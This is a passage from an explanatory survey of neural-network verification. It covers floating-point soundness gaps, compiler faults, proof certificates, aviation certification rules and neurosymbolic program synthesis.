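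*CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness* explains that CAISAR handles properties involving several networks by merging the networks into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object to such merging in general, because the verified file is no longer the one engineers deploy and the verifier cannot share bounds between copies of a network. Verifiers that fully support VNN-LIB 2.0 would make merging unnecessary.

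### Proof-carrying neurosymbolic code

George Necula introduced the term "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s for a program that comes with a proof of its safety. Komendantskaya proposes extending the idea to neurosymbolic programs, which combine ordinary code with neural networks. The artefact would contain the ordinary code, the network, the code that converts between them, and proofs of all three parts of the argument. A compiler proved sound would preserve these guarantees.

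So far, researchers have built separate pieces of this. Vehicle connects the three parts of the proof. Another group has built a verified program that checks Marabou's proofs, but Vehicle does not use it yet, so the Agda proof still relies on Vehicle's record being correct. Researchers have also formalised several differentiable logics in the proof assistant Rocq, though only for formulas without "for every" or "there exists". Daggitt and colleagues believe their car proof is the first complete one to combine a network verifier and a proof assistant in this way.

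Vehicle cannot handle Komendantskaya's own example, in which one car follows another, as in the previous section. The safe gap depends on the square of the closing speed, so Vehicle would reject the specification as nonlinear. Vehicle also has no connection to KeYmaera X, which could handle the cars' differential equations. Teuber and colleagues can verify networks against such conditions, but with separate tools.

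Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally replace all these tools with a single language for training, specification and proof, whose type-checker also checks the proofs. They concede that it would have to compete with established Python frameworks, and that checking such detailed types efficiently is still difficult. In the short term, they recommend that existing tools publish exact definitions of their inputs and outputs, ideally with certificates for their results. VNN-LIB 2.0 already provides exact definitions for verifier queries, and its developers have received proposals for a standard certificate format.

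## From the verified model to the running machine

The Agda proof that the car stays on the road treats the network's output as an exact real number. The computer in the car rounds most of its results, and it runs code that has passed through an exporter and a compiler. The proof applies to the car only if the rounding, the exporter and the compiler don't change the network's behaviour enough to matter.

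To close this gap, Cordeiro and colleagues would accept either verifying the program that actually runs, or verifying an idealised network and showing that each later step preserves the guarantee.

### Exporting the network

Engineers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and export it to an ONNX file for the verifier. Some exporters run the network once on a sample input and record the operations it performs. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a recording can miss control flow. If a camera network uses extra layers for dark images and an engineer exports it with a daylight image, the file lacks those layers, and a proof about the file does not cover the network's behavior on dark images.

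An exporter can also keep every operation but apply one to the wrong dimension. Suppose a network scores ten images at once for ten classes. It should add the first bias to the first class's score for every image. If it instead adds that bias to all ten scores of the first image, the result is still a ten-by-ten table and no error message appears, but the biases no longer affect which class scores highest. A verifier may prove this wrong version robust, and the proof will be valid for that version but won't apply to the intended network.

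### Why the order of a sum matters

Networks commonly run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold 24 significant binary digits. From 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 upwards, neighbouring values are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

With 64-bit numbers both orders give 1, and the same problem first appears at 2⁵³.

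A neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the machine. A single processor core often adds from left to right, while a graphics processor computes partial sums in parallel and then combines them. The software library and the number of images processed together can also change the order, and on some systems the order varies from run to run.

Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that the interval can still exclude the deployed network's output. Suppose a verifier calculates the second sum above. No step needs rounding, so it returns an interval that contains only 1. A deployed network that adds in the first order returns 0, which is outside the interval.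 Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the exact answer is also 1.

A verifier could get a safe lower bound by adding the numbers in the order that gives the lowest result, but that order is hard to find. Adding the largest numbers first does not always produce it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Verification is much easier if the deployed machine always adds in one known order with known precision, because the verifier can then use the same order.

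### Robustness proofs that failed in deployment

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs about two ordinary image classifiers. For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, had proved robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then searched for a change covered by the proof that altered the deployed network's answer. They ran this search with each of five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

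The darkened images were chosen to be as close to failure as possible, so this result does not mean that a quarter of robustness proofs are false. Each search started from an image on which the correct class was usually only just ahead. The search always succeeded when that lead was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ and never when it was above 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. CROWN's looser bounds also gave some protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claims about those. Jia and Rinard obtained a false proof from CROWN only with a network they had built for the purpose.

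Szász and colleagues examined what a malicious supplier could do by modifying a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

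They then ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight detected the version that depended on the number of images. None reliably detected the version that depended on precision or the hardest of the three versions that depended on order. The hardest version never misbehaved in the eight deployment settings they tried, so the verifiers missed an order that is possible but nobody observed. The precision result is harder to dismiss because it requires only that the verifier and the deployed network use different number formats.

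Jia and Rinard consider several remedies:

- An engineer could prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claim it only up to 0.09999. This leaves a margin, but nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough.
- A verifier could use an exact solver. Its answer would then hold only for a network that also computes exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.
- A verifier could widen its bounds to include the rounding errors of one particular implementation. Switching to Winograd convolution or to a chip with lower precision would invalidate the proof.
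- The network could restrict its values to a coarse grid. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is at most 0.004, a computed 0.374 must stand for 0.37, so rounding to the grid removes the error completely.

The last remedy makes a proof both sound and complete, but researchers have studied the training of such networks much less.

### Verifying the code that runs

Software verifiers, which engineers use to find bugs in ordinary programs, can reason about floating-point numbers bit by bit, so in principle they could verify a network's actual code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight verifiers on 912 C programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

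Rounding can make even a single function lose a property it has in exact arithmetic. SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives about 0.93749994.

Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The table shows the shares of programs that the average verifier judged correctly and incorrectly. The verifier gave no answer for the rest.

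| Program | Number | Correct | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a limited rate of change | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks that encode logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted patterns | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
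| Controllers from reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The tools behind these averages differed widely. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 violations that do not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. PeSCo was the only tool that reported false properties as proved, which it did ten times. Some of the wrong answers come from functions such as the exponential, whose exact results the C standard does not specify. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, CBMC's false alarms on the affected programs almost disappeared.

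The bit-level problem is much harder, as results on networks that encode formulas show. In VNN-COMP, network verifiers solved such problems with up to 100 variables. ESBMC solved every problem with five variables, four problems with eight variables and none with more. ESBMC has also not improved steadily. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

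The benchmark also gives some idea of how often rounding matters in networks that nobody has tampered with. Manino and colleagues took 208 properties for which network verifiers had found counterexamples and replayed the counterexamples in C. They reproduced the violations for all but two properties. This check covers only violations, so it does not show how many properties proved over the real numbers fail in the C code.

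### What a compiler changes

A deep-learning compiler takes a network as a graph, in which each node is an operation such as a matrix multiplication and each edge carries an array of numbers. It replaces parts of the graph with faster equivalents, then produces kernels, the small programs that run on the chip.

One such rewrite turns (x · a) · b into x · (a · b). If x is a large array and a and b are fixed numbers, the compiler can multiply a by b in advance and save a pass over the array. The two expressions are equal for real numbers but can differ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. If an element of x is 10⁻³⁰ and a and b are both 10²⁰, the original returns 10¹⁰, while the rewritten version first computes 10⁴⁰, which is too large for the format and becomes infinity.

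Fusion combines several operations into one kernel. Without it, a layer might multiply its input by its weights, write the result to memory, read it back to add the biases, and do the same for ReLU. A fused kernel keeps the intermediate values on the chip, which saves time but can change their precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. If one kernel stores this sum in bfloat16 and the next subtracts 256, the result is 0, whereas a fused kernel that works in 32 bits returns 1.

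A mismatch of this kind affected Claude, Anthropic's language model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Claude computed next-token probabilities in bfloat16, while part of Google's TPU chips works natively in 32 bits. XLA, the compiler for these chips, raised some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and that token was sometimes excluded altogether. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

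In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a different compiler bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. The operation returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug was hard to find because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after top-k and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to two other models. It switched to an exact version of the operation and accepted a small loss of speed. The other two issues in the postmortem were a routing error and a server misconfiguration, not compiler faults.

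Such a fault can invalidate the bounds on bad responses from the section on language models, because they were correctly calculated from the model's probabilities but the deployed system no longer samples from those probabilities. In that section's example, the lower bound of 0.54 on passing the check came entirely from responses that start with token A. If the sampler drops A, which had probability 0.6, the probability of token B rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The forbidden response after B then has probability 0.375 instead of 0.15, and the lower bound no longer holds.

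### Proofs about rewrites and training plans

A compiler's rewrite rules are easier to verify than the whole compiler, but each rule has to work for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for each rule it can express, it is enough to check arrays up to a certain number of dimensions. An SMT solver then checks this finite set of cases. TensorRight proved 115 of 175 rules from XLA's algebraic simplifier, whereas the closest earlier automatic tool could express only 18.

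TensorRight's proofs cover rules that researchers rewrote in its own language, so a programmer's mistake in XLA's implementation of a rule could still produce wrong code. Proofs over real numbers also don't rule out the overflow in the example above. CompCert, a C compiler, offers a much stronger guarantee, a proof that it translates whole programs correctly.

The same idea works for the plans that divide a model's training among thousands of processors. Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One processor can compute w₁x₁ and another w₂x₂, as long as the plan then adds the results exactly once. If the plan skips the addition or does it twice, training may continue without an error message and waste a great deal of computing time. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributed plan with the original single-machine calculation and proves that they are mathematically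 equivalent. It checks the plan in stages and shrinks the arrays in a way that preserves the result. It verified training plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion.

These models are thousands of times larger than any network in VNN-COMP, but TrainVerify only has to prove a much simpler property, that two calculations match. This doesn't establish anything about what the trained model will do. TrainVerify also checks only the plan, not the kernels that carry it out, so it doesn't rule out rounding errors or faulty kernels.

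### Proofs that a small program can check

Even if the deployed network matches the verified one exactly, the verifier may contain a bug, and VNN-COMP penalizes wrong verdicts but does not catch every false proof. To guard against this, a verifier can output a proof for a much simpler program to check.

The network from the section on verification algorithms shows how this works. It computes y = h₁ + h₂, and the claim is that y never exceeds 2.5. In the case where both neurons are on, the network consists of three equations:

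x₁ + x₂ − h₁ = 0

x₁ − x₂ − h₂ = 0

h₁ + h₂ − y = 0

Adding the three equations gives 2x₁ − y = 0. But x₁ is at most 1, and in any counterexample y is above 2.5, so 2x₁ − y is below −0.5 and cannot be 0. The proof for this case is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1), which are the numbers of times the checker must add each equation. By Farkas' lemma, such a list exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The full proof is a tree of case splits with one list for each final case, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

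Verifiers derive many tighter bounds during the search, and each needs its own list. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) measured the proofs produced by Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle uses. On ACAS Xu, the average proof contained about 302,000 lists. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 problems, even with 16 gigabytes.

Most of the derived bounds are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues work backwards from each final contradiction, keeping only the bounds it depends on. They also use any slack in the contradiction to drop more bounds. In the example above, the sum is at least 0.5 below zero, so the proof can do without a bound if removing it raises the upper limit on the sum by 0.3, but not if it raises the limit by 0.6.

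On ACAS Xu, this reduced the average proof to about 53,000 lists and cut checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took about 11% longer. Across six benchmarks, the best methods made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by roughly 30% to 88%. The backward search alone eliminated the memory failures on ACAS Xu and raised the number of solved problems from 123 to 151.

Proofs still take a lot of computing time. Marabou had a limit of five hours per problem, whereas α,β-CROWN solves the whole ACAS Xu benchmark without proofs in under two minutes per problem. The proofs also describe the network with real-number equations, so they protect against bugs in the verifier but not against rounding in the deployed network.

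### What TorchLean proves and what it trusts

TorchLean, a framework that George and colleagues built in the proof assistant Lean, is designed to keep these steps in one place. A programmer writes a network in a PyTorch-like style. TorchLean turns it into a graph with an exact mathematical meaning, then uses that graph to run, train and verify the network. The size of each array is part of its type, so Lean rejects many array-size mistakes before the program runs.

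| Part | What TorchLean formalises | What users still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | The meaning of each supported operation and of the whole graph | That an imported file matches the original network |
| Training | A proof that backpropagation computes the correct derivatives over the real numbers | Gradient code on graphics processors |
| 32-bit arithmetic | A bit-level model, with proofs about its rounding | That the hardware behaves like the model |
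| Output bounds | Proofs that interval bounds are sound, and a checker for CROWN certificates | Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, where the checker uses them |
| Functions such as the exponential | Conditions on the results | An outside library that supplies reliable bounds |
| Fast execution | The mathematical definition that each kernel should follow | The kernels themselves |

TorchLean's own methods proved only 6 of 30 robustness problems for a handwritten-digit classifier. An outside program using α-CROWN reported 13, but George and colleagues do not count those as TorchLean results until Lean has checked them. The checks in this test used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about, so even the six results depend on arithmetic outside the formal proof.

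TorchLean can also run a network with its bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic, but this is very slow. In one experiment, a training step for a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. Practical use therefore requires the unverified kernels for graphics processors. Some of these add numbers in an order that varies between runs, so TorchLean records their agreement with the formal definitions as an assumption. George and colleagues suggest replacing this assumption with stronger tests or, eventually, with verified kernels for the most important operations.

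## What certification in regulated industries requires

An aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before its software can be used on passenger flights. Engineers and regulators agree on what evidence is enough for ordinary software, and that evidence can include formal proof. They are still writing the rules for trained neural networks.

### How ordinary aircraft software gets approved

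The main software standard in civil aviation is DO-178C, which dates from 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way of complying with the law. Engineers first analyse the aircraft and give each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the effect a failure could have. A failure at level A could cause a crash, one at level C could have a "major" effect, such as a large increase in the crew's workload, and one at level E has no effect on safety.

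Engineers then refine the requirements in steps. Suppose the aircraft must warn its pilot when it is below 500 feet with the landing gear up. High-level software requirements state this precisely, and low-level requirements describe it in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Engineers must trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements exposes any code that no requirement covers, which might do something unexpected in flight. As Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, engineers also have to show that the system stays safe when equipment fails or sensors send invalid data.

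Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, run them and record which parts of the code ran. At level C, every statement must run. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Three tests do this for the landing-gear warning: one with the aircraft low and the gear up, one with only the aircraft low, and one with only the gear up. The warning sounds in the first test, and changing either condition alone silences it. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

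DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They have to show that the method is sound and its assumptions hold. Because a proof covers all inputs at once, they don't count executed statements but show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains no unintended data flows or dead code. They still have to run some tests on the real hardware. Collins Aerospace (2019), an avionics manufacturer, expected formal methods to eliminate "some, but not all" testing and named lower costs as the real reason for using them.

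### Why a trained network breaks traceability

The program that runs a small network loops over the weights, multiplies, adds and applies ReLU. Each line traces to a low-level requirement such as "multiply each input by its weight". But no requirement explains why one weight is 0.33 and another 1.13, even though the network's behaviour depends on those numbers. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to US regulators by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes this as the gap in current certification, because the machine develops the low-level design and nobody can trace it directly to functional needs.

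Structural coverage also becomes almost meaningless. In network A from the first section, all three hidden units can share one ReLU function. For the input (3, 2), the units receive 1, 2 and −2, so one test exercises both outcomes of ReLU and every line of the program. Network B can run on the same program with different weights. Its output for (10, 10) is too low, but no coverage measurement would reveal this, because the fault is in the weights, not the code.

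A formal proof can restore some of the missing traceability. The proof that network A never returns less than either input links a functional requirement directly to the weights, without a low-level design in between. However, it doesn't help a reviewer trace the weights back to requirements. A reviewer of ordinary code can ask what each line is for, whereas a network with ten proven properties may still do something undesirable that none of them covers.

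### What EASA asks for

EASA's response is learning assurance, which adds evidence about the data and the training to the usual evidence about the software. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and up again through verification. The W adds a second V for learning. Engineers prepare the data, train the model and verify the result before implementing the model on its target computer. They then verify the implemented model, independently recheck the data and the learning, and finally check the original requirements.

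EASA's current guidance is Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act or decide under human oversight (Level 2). The concept paper has no legal force of its own, but EASA has applied earlier issues to certification projects through special conditions, which are binding for those projects.

EASA has examined formal methods in detail but does not require them. Its April 2023 report with Collins Aerospace, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, studies how these methods could support learning assurance, using the example of a network that estimates the remaining useful life of aircraft equipment. According to EASA, the report addresses the stability of both the trained model and the learning algorithm. A model is stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output, and a network verifier can prove this for a given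 set of inputs. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data lead to similar models, which proofs about a single trained network cannot establish.

Collins Aerospace (2023) says one of the project's goals is for formal methods to become an "anticipated means of compliance" for several key objectives, meaning that EASA expects to accept them. The report recommends no particular tool. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers still have no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use for EASA's objectives. A manufacturer with a finished proof therefore has to negotiate how much it counts toward compliance.

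Binding rules will take longer. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public could comment until March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. The next issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released as a draft in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (Level 3).

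In a summary of its approach for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing, data quality and performance monitoring among the evidence it expects. It also asks how developers verify that a model generalises and is robust. The summary does not mention formal methods, so a developer could answer with a proof, tests or both.

### The joint aviation standard

SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. As with DO-178C, the standard will have practical force only once authorities accept it as a means of compliance.

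The first issue will cover only supervised learning, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Manufacturers cannot use it above level C, which excludes any network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Those are the networks for which a proof would be most valuable. The committee takes what it calls a performance-based approach, in which safety means meeting performance thresholds with an accepted rate of error. A proof that a property holds for every input could add to the evidence for safety, but it would not replace the performance measurements.

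The standard is also late. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, once gave the end of 2025 as the target. The first American ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and by August the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by mid-2027.

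### International and automotive standards

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. Engineers can use it to structure a robustness proof, but it does not specify how robust a particular product has to be.

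ISO 26262, the established standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, recommends formal verification of software units only at its two highest safety levels, and even there it recommends ordinary inspections more strongly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this framework to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard requires. It centres on an assurance argument, in which the manufacturer explains why its evidence shows that the AI system is safe enough. That evidence can include a proof, but the specification does not require one.

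### A review of 46 studies

The research manufacturers could draw on is mostly at an early stage. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed studies from 2020 to June 2025 and selected 46 of the 916 papers returned.

Reachability and over-approximation account for 12 of the studies, SMT solving for 11, model checking for 9, run-time verification for 7 and integer programming for 4. Shields, control barrier functions and statistical risk bounds account for one each. Model checking explores all states of a simplified model of the system, so it can miss behaviour that the simplification leaves out.

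Newcomb and Ochoa classify the applications mainly by type of network or task and only occasionally by industry. Controllers are the largest group, with 11 studies, followed by perception and reinforcement-learning policies, with five each. At least three studies concern aircraft. One uses integer programming to check monotonicity in an avionics system, meaning the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. The other two concern collision avoidance.

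The review does not count deployed systems, and none of its summaries describes a verified network in regular service. Many evaluations use small, specialised benchmarks without real-world validation. Only seven of the 46 papers explicitly discuss their limitations, and another six do so partially. Nearly all the papers apply formal methods after training, so a failed proof may mean retraining the network.

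These figures probably understate the amount of research, because the search required words such as "testing" and "safety-critical", and Newcomb and Ochoa excluded preprints and papers on security. But a wider search would not necessarily find more deployed systems, since manufacturers have few accepted rules for deploying them.

### A chain of evidence for an airborne network

The two collision-avoidance studies in the review cover different parts of a safety argument. Genin and colleagues (2021) divided the possible situations into small boxes, calculated which vertical accelerations are safe in each box, and used an SMT solver to check that the network always chooses one of them. Cofer and colleagues (2022) built a run-time monitor that switches to a safe backup plan when the network's plan is unsafe. Combined with the steps of the W-shaped process, these methods can form a complete chain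 of argument.

Suppose a small network has to steer an uncrewed aircraft so that it passes at least 100 metres above another aircraft in level flight. The two will pass in 20 seconds. The network reads the height difference h in metres and the vertical speed v in metres per second, and chooses an upward acceleration a, which the aircraft then holds. The final separation is

h + 20v + 200a.

In the box where h is between 0 and 20 and v is between −1 and 1, the worst case is h = 0 and v = −1, which requires an acceleration of at least 0.6 m/s². If the verifier proves that the network never outputs less than 0.6 in this box, the separation is sufficient for every state in it.

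The check can fail even though the aircraft is safe, as with the car in a crosswind, and smaller boxes make the check less strict. Where h is between 10 and 20 and v is between 0 and 1, the limit is only 0.45. Some boxes may still be unproven when the computing time runs out, and the monitor has to cover those.

| Link in the argument | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separation of 100 metres is enough | Hazard analysis by experts | Judgement |
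| Accelerations above the limit give that separation | Equations of motion | Proof, for the modelled aircraft |
| The training data represent real encounters | Analysis of the data and the intended operating conditions | Statistics and judgement |
| The network also works well on new data | Results on separate test data | Testing |
| The network stays above the limit | Verifier's result for each box | Proof, where the verifier succeeds |
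| The monitor replaces unsafe commands | Code derived from a formal specification | Proof, if the readings are correct and a safe backup exists |
| The compiled program matches the verified network | Comparison of outputs on the target computer | Mostly testing |
| The sensors are accurate enough | Laboratory and flight trials | Testing |
| The whole argument is sufficient | The authority's review | Judgement |

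Existing aviation guidelines let designers assign a component a lower assurance level if an independent component, developed to a higher level, protects against its errors. A network with a suitable monitor might therefore qualify for level C, and so for the new standard. The monitor is ordinary software, so DO-178C and DO-333 apply to it in full.

Engineers usually support claims about a neural network's performance on new data with statistical bounds, which hold with a stated confidence. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method from Collins Aerospace that aims to replace these bounds with mathematical guarantees.

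The proofs in the table depend on the tests. For example, if sensor trials show that the altitude reading can be 10 metres too high, the limit for the first box has to rise from 0.6 to 0.65.

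## Programs with learned parts: neurosymbolic programming

Reviewers cannot trace a network's weights back to requirements, so a system is easier to review when fewer of its decisions depend on weights. Suppose a machine must not start until its two guards are closed, and a camera watches each guard. An engineer could train one large network to take both pictures and output "start" or "stop". Alternatively, a small network could label each picture "open" or "closed", and one line of ordinary code could start the machine only if both labels are "closed". The second design is a neurosymbolic program, and the line of code is its symbolic part.

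An engineer can write the symbolic code by hand, as here, or a learning algorithm can find it. Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Neurosymbolic Programming*, describe the general learning problem. A program has a structure α, which is its code with the numbers left out, and parameters θ, which are those numbers, including the weights of any networks. The algorithm looks for

the α and θ that minimise the loss L(α, θ), subject to hard constraints.

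The loss measures how badly the program fits the data. A hard constraint is a requirement that a computer can check unambiguously, such as an input–output example or a formal property. The structure must come from a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. The language's grammar lists the pieces of code that can fill each gap in an unfinished program.

Gradient descent works for θ because a small change in a weight changes the loss slightly, which shows the direction of improvement. It doesn't work directly for α, since no program lies halfway between "both guards are closed" and "either guard is closed". The algorithm has to try different structures, and their number grows quickly. If a program has eight gaps and ten pieces of code fit each one, there are 100 million structures, and training them one after another for a minute each would take about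 190 years.

### Letting a network guide the search

A network trained on many solved tasks can shorten the search by predicting from a new task's examples which programs are likely. DeepCoder, an early system of this kind, predicts which functions the program will need. With 30 functions, there are about 24 million possible sequences of five. If the network narrows the list to eight functions, only 32,768 sequences remain. But DeepCoder gives zero probability to any program that uses an excluded function, so it cannot find the right program if the network excludes a function that program needs.

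Later systems rank programs instead. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes RobustFill, which reads the examples and predicts a program piece by piece while keeping several promising candidates. AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, produces many programs and runs them on test inputs generated by another network. It groups the programs that behave identically and submits one from each group, so it doesn't waste attempts on duplicates.

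A guiding network does not have to be reliable. If the task includes hard constraints, ordinary code can check each proposed program against them, so a bad prediction only wastes time.

### Filling the gaps with temporary networks

*Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) uses neural networks to estimate how good an unfinished program could become. Its method, NEAR, fills each gap in the program with a temporary network and trains the result on the data. Because a large enough network can imitate any code that might fill the gap, the error after training is an optimistic estimate of the error the finished program could reach.

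NEAR minimises the sum of this error and a structural cost, which rises with every grammar rule the program uses. Suppose the search has already found a finished program with a total of 0.25. If an unfinished program has a structural cost of 0.05 and an error of 0.30 with networks in its gaps, no completed version can have a total below 0.35, so the search discards them all after one round of training. Another unfinished program, with a structural cost of 0.10 and an error of 0.12, could still reach 0.22, so the search continues from there.

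This reasoning assumes that training finds the best possible network. Shah and colleagues prove that if the estimate is never more than ε too high, the search returns a program at most ε worse than the best one. The proof does not give a value for ε, and a network that trains badly can still make the search discard a good program.

They tested NEAR on recordings of mice, fruit flies and basketball players, with two standard search algorithms (A* and branch and bound). The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real events detected. Each score is the average of three runs.

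| Task | Best of four other search methods | NEAR with A* | NEAR with branch and bound | Recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mice: sniffing | 0.338 | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.481 |
| Mice: no behaviour of interest | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.785 |
| Flies: seven actions | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.964 |
| Basketball: who has the ball | 0.857 | 0.918 | 0.903 | 0.950 |

NEAR beat the other searches on three tasks, but the network scored highest on all four. The programs are easier to inspect than the network. For example, the code of one short program for sniffing shows why its F1 score is only 0.22. The program checks whether the intruding mouse is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom, so it has learned where sniffing tends to happen in the recordings. A longer program scored 0.46, but Shah and colleagues found it harder to interpret.

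Even a short program can mislead a reader. Another sniffing program, with an accuracy of 0.87 against 0.89 for the recurrent network, has the form "if c > 0 then A else B", where c = 0.0217d − 0.2785 and d is the distance between the mice. Shah and colleagues interpret it as reporting a sniff when the mice are close, and otherwise when their accelerations are similar. But gradient descent needs smooth functions, so NEAR replaces the "if" with a blend:

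w·A + (1 − w)·B, where w = 1/(1 + e^(−βc)).

With a large β, w is close to 0 or 1 and the blend behaves like an ordinary "if". With β = 1, two mice at distance zero would give w = 0.43, so both branches would count almost equally. Anyone verifying such a program has to verify the blend.

### Learning a library

Programmers save work by putting code they use often into functions, and DreamCoder automates this. It starts with basic operations and a set of training tasks. It solves the tasks it can, trains a network to guide later searches, and looks for code that its solutions share. Chaudhuri gives the example of one program that replaces every full stop in a text with a hyphen and another that replaces every hyphen with a comma. Both go through the text and apply the rule "if the character is *a*, replace it with *b*; otherwise keep it". DreamCoder adds this pattern to its library as a function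 with *a* and *b* as inputs.

The new function makes later searches much shorter. Without it, the first program needs about eight symbols, and with 20 choices for each symbol, there are about 26 billion programs of that length. With the function as a 21st choice, the program needs only four symbols, and there are fewer than 200,000 programs of that length.

Repeated code can be hard to spot because two programs can express the same calculation differently. DreamCoder therefore rewrites programs into equivalent forms before comparing them. On tasks based on physics equations, it started with only basic list operations and arithmetic and built functions for adding vectors and computing dot products. A successor, Stitch, finds shared code by a different kind of search and is several orders of magnitude faster.

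Libraries can also contain trained networks. A system called Houdini can train a network to recognise a digit, then reuse it in a program that counts how often the digit appears in a list of pictures. Houdini doesn't have to learn to recognise the digit again, but any error in the network carries over to the new program.

### Language models as a source of programs

DeepCoder and RobustFill needed training tasks in their own small domain-specific languages. A large language model has learned from much public code, so it can write a program in a general-purpose language from a description in words. A domain-specific language is therefore optional, and the search can start from complete programs.

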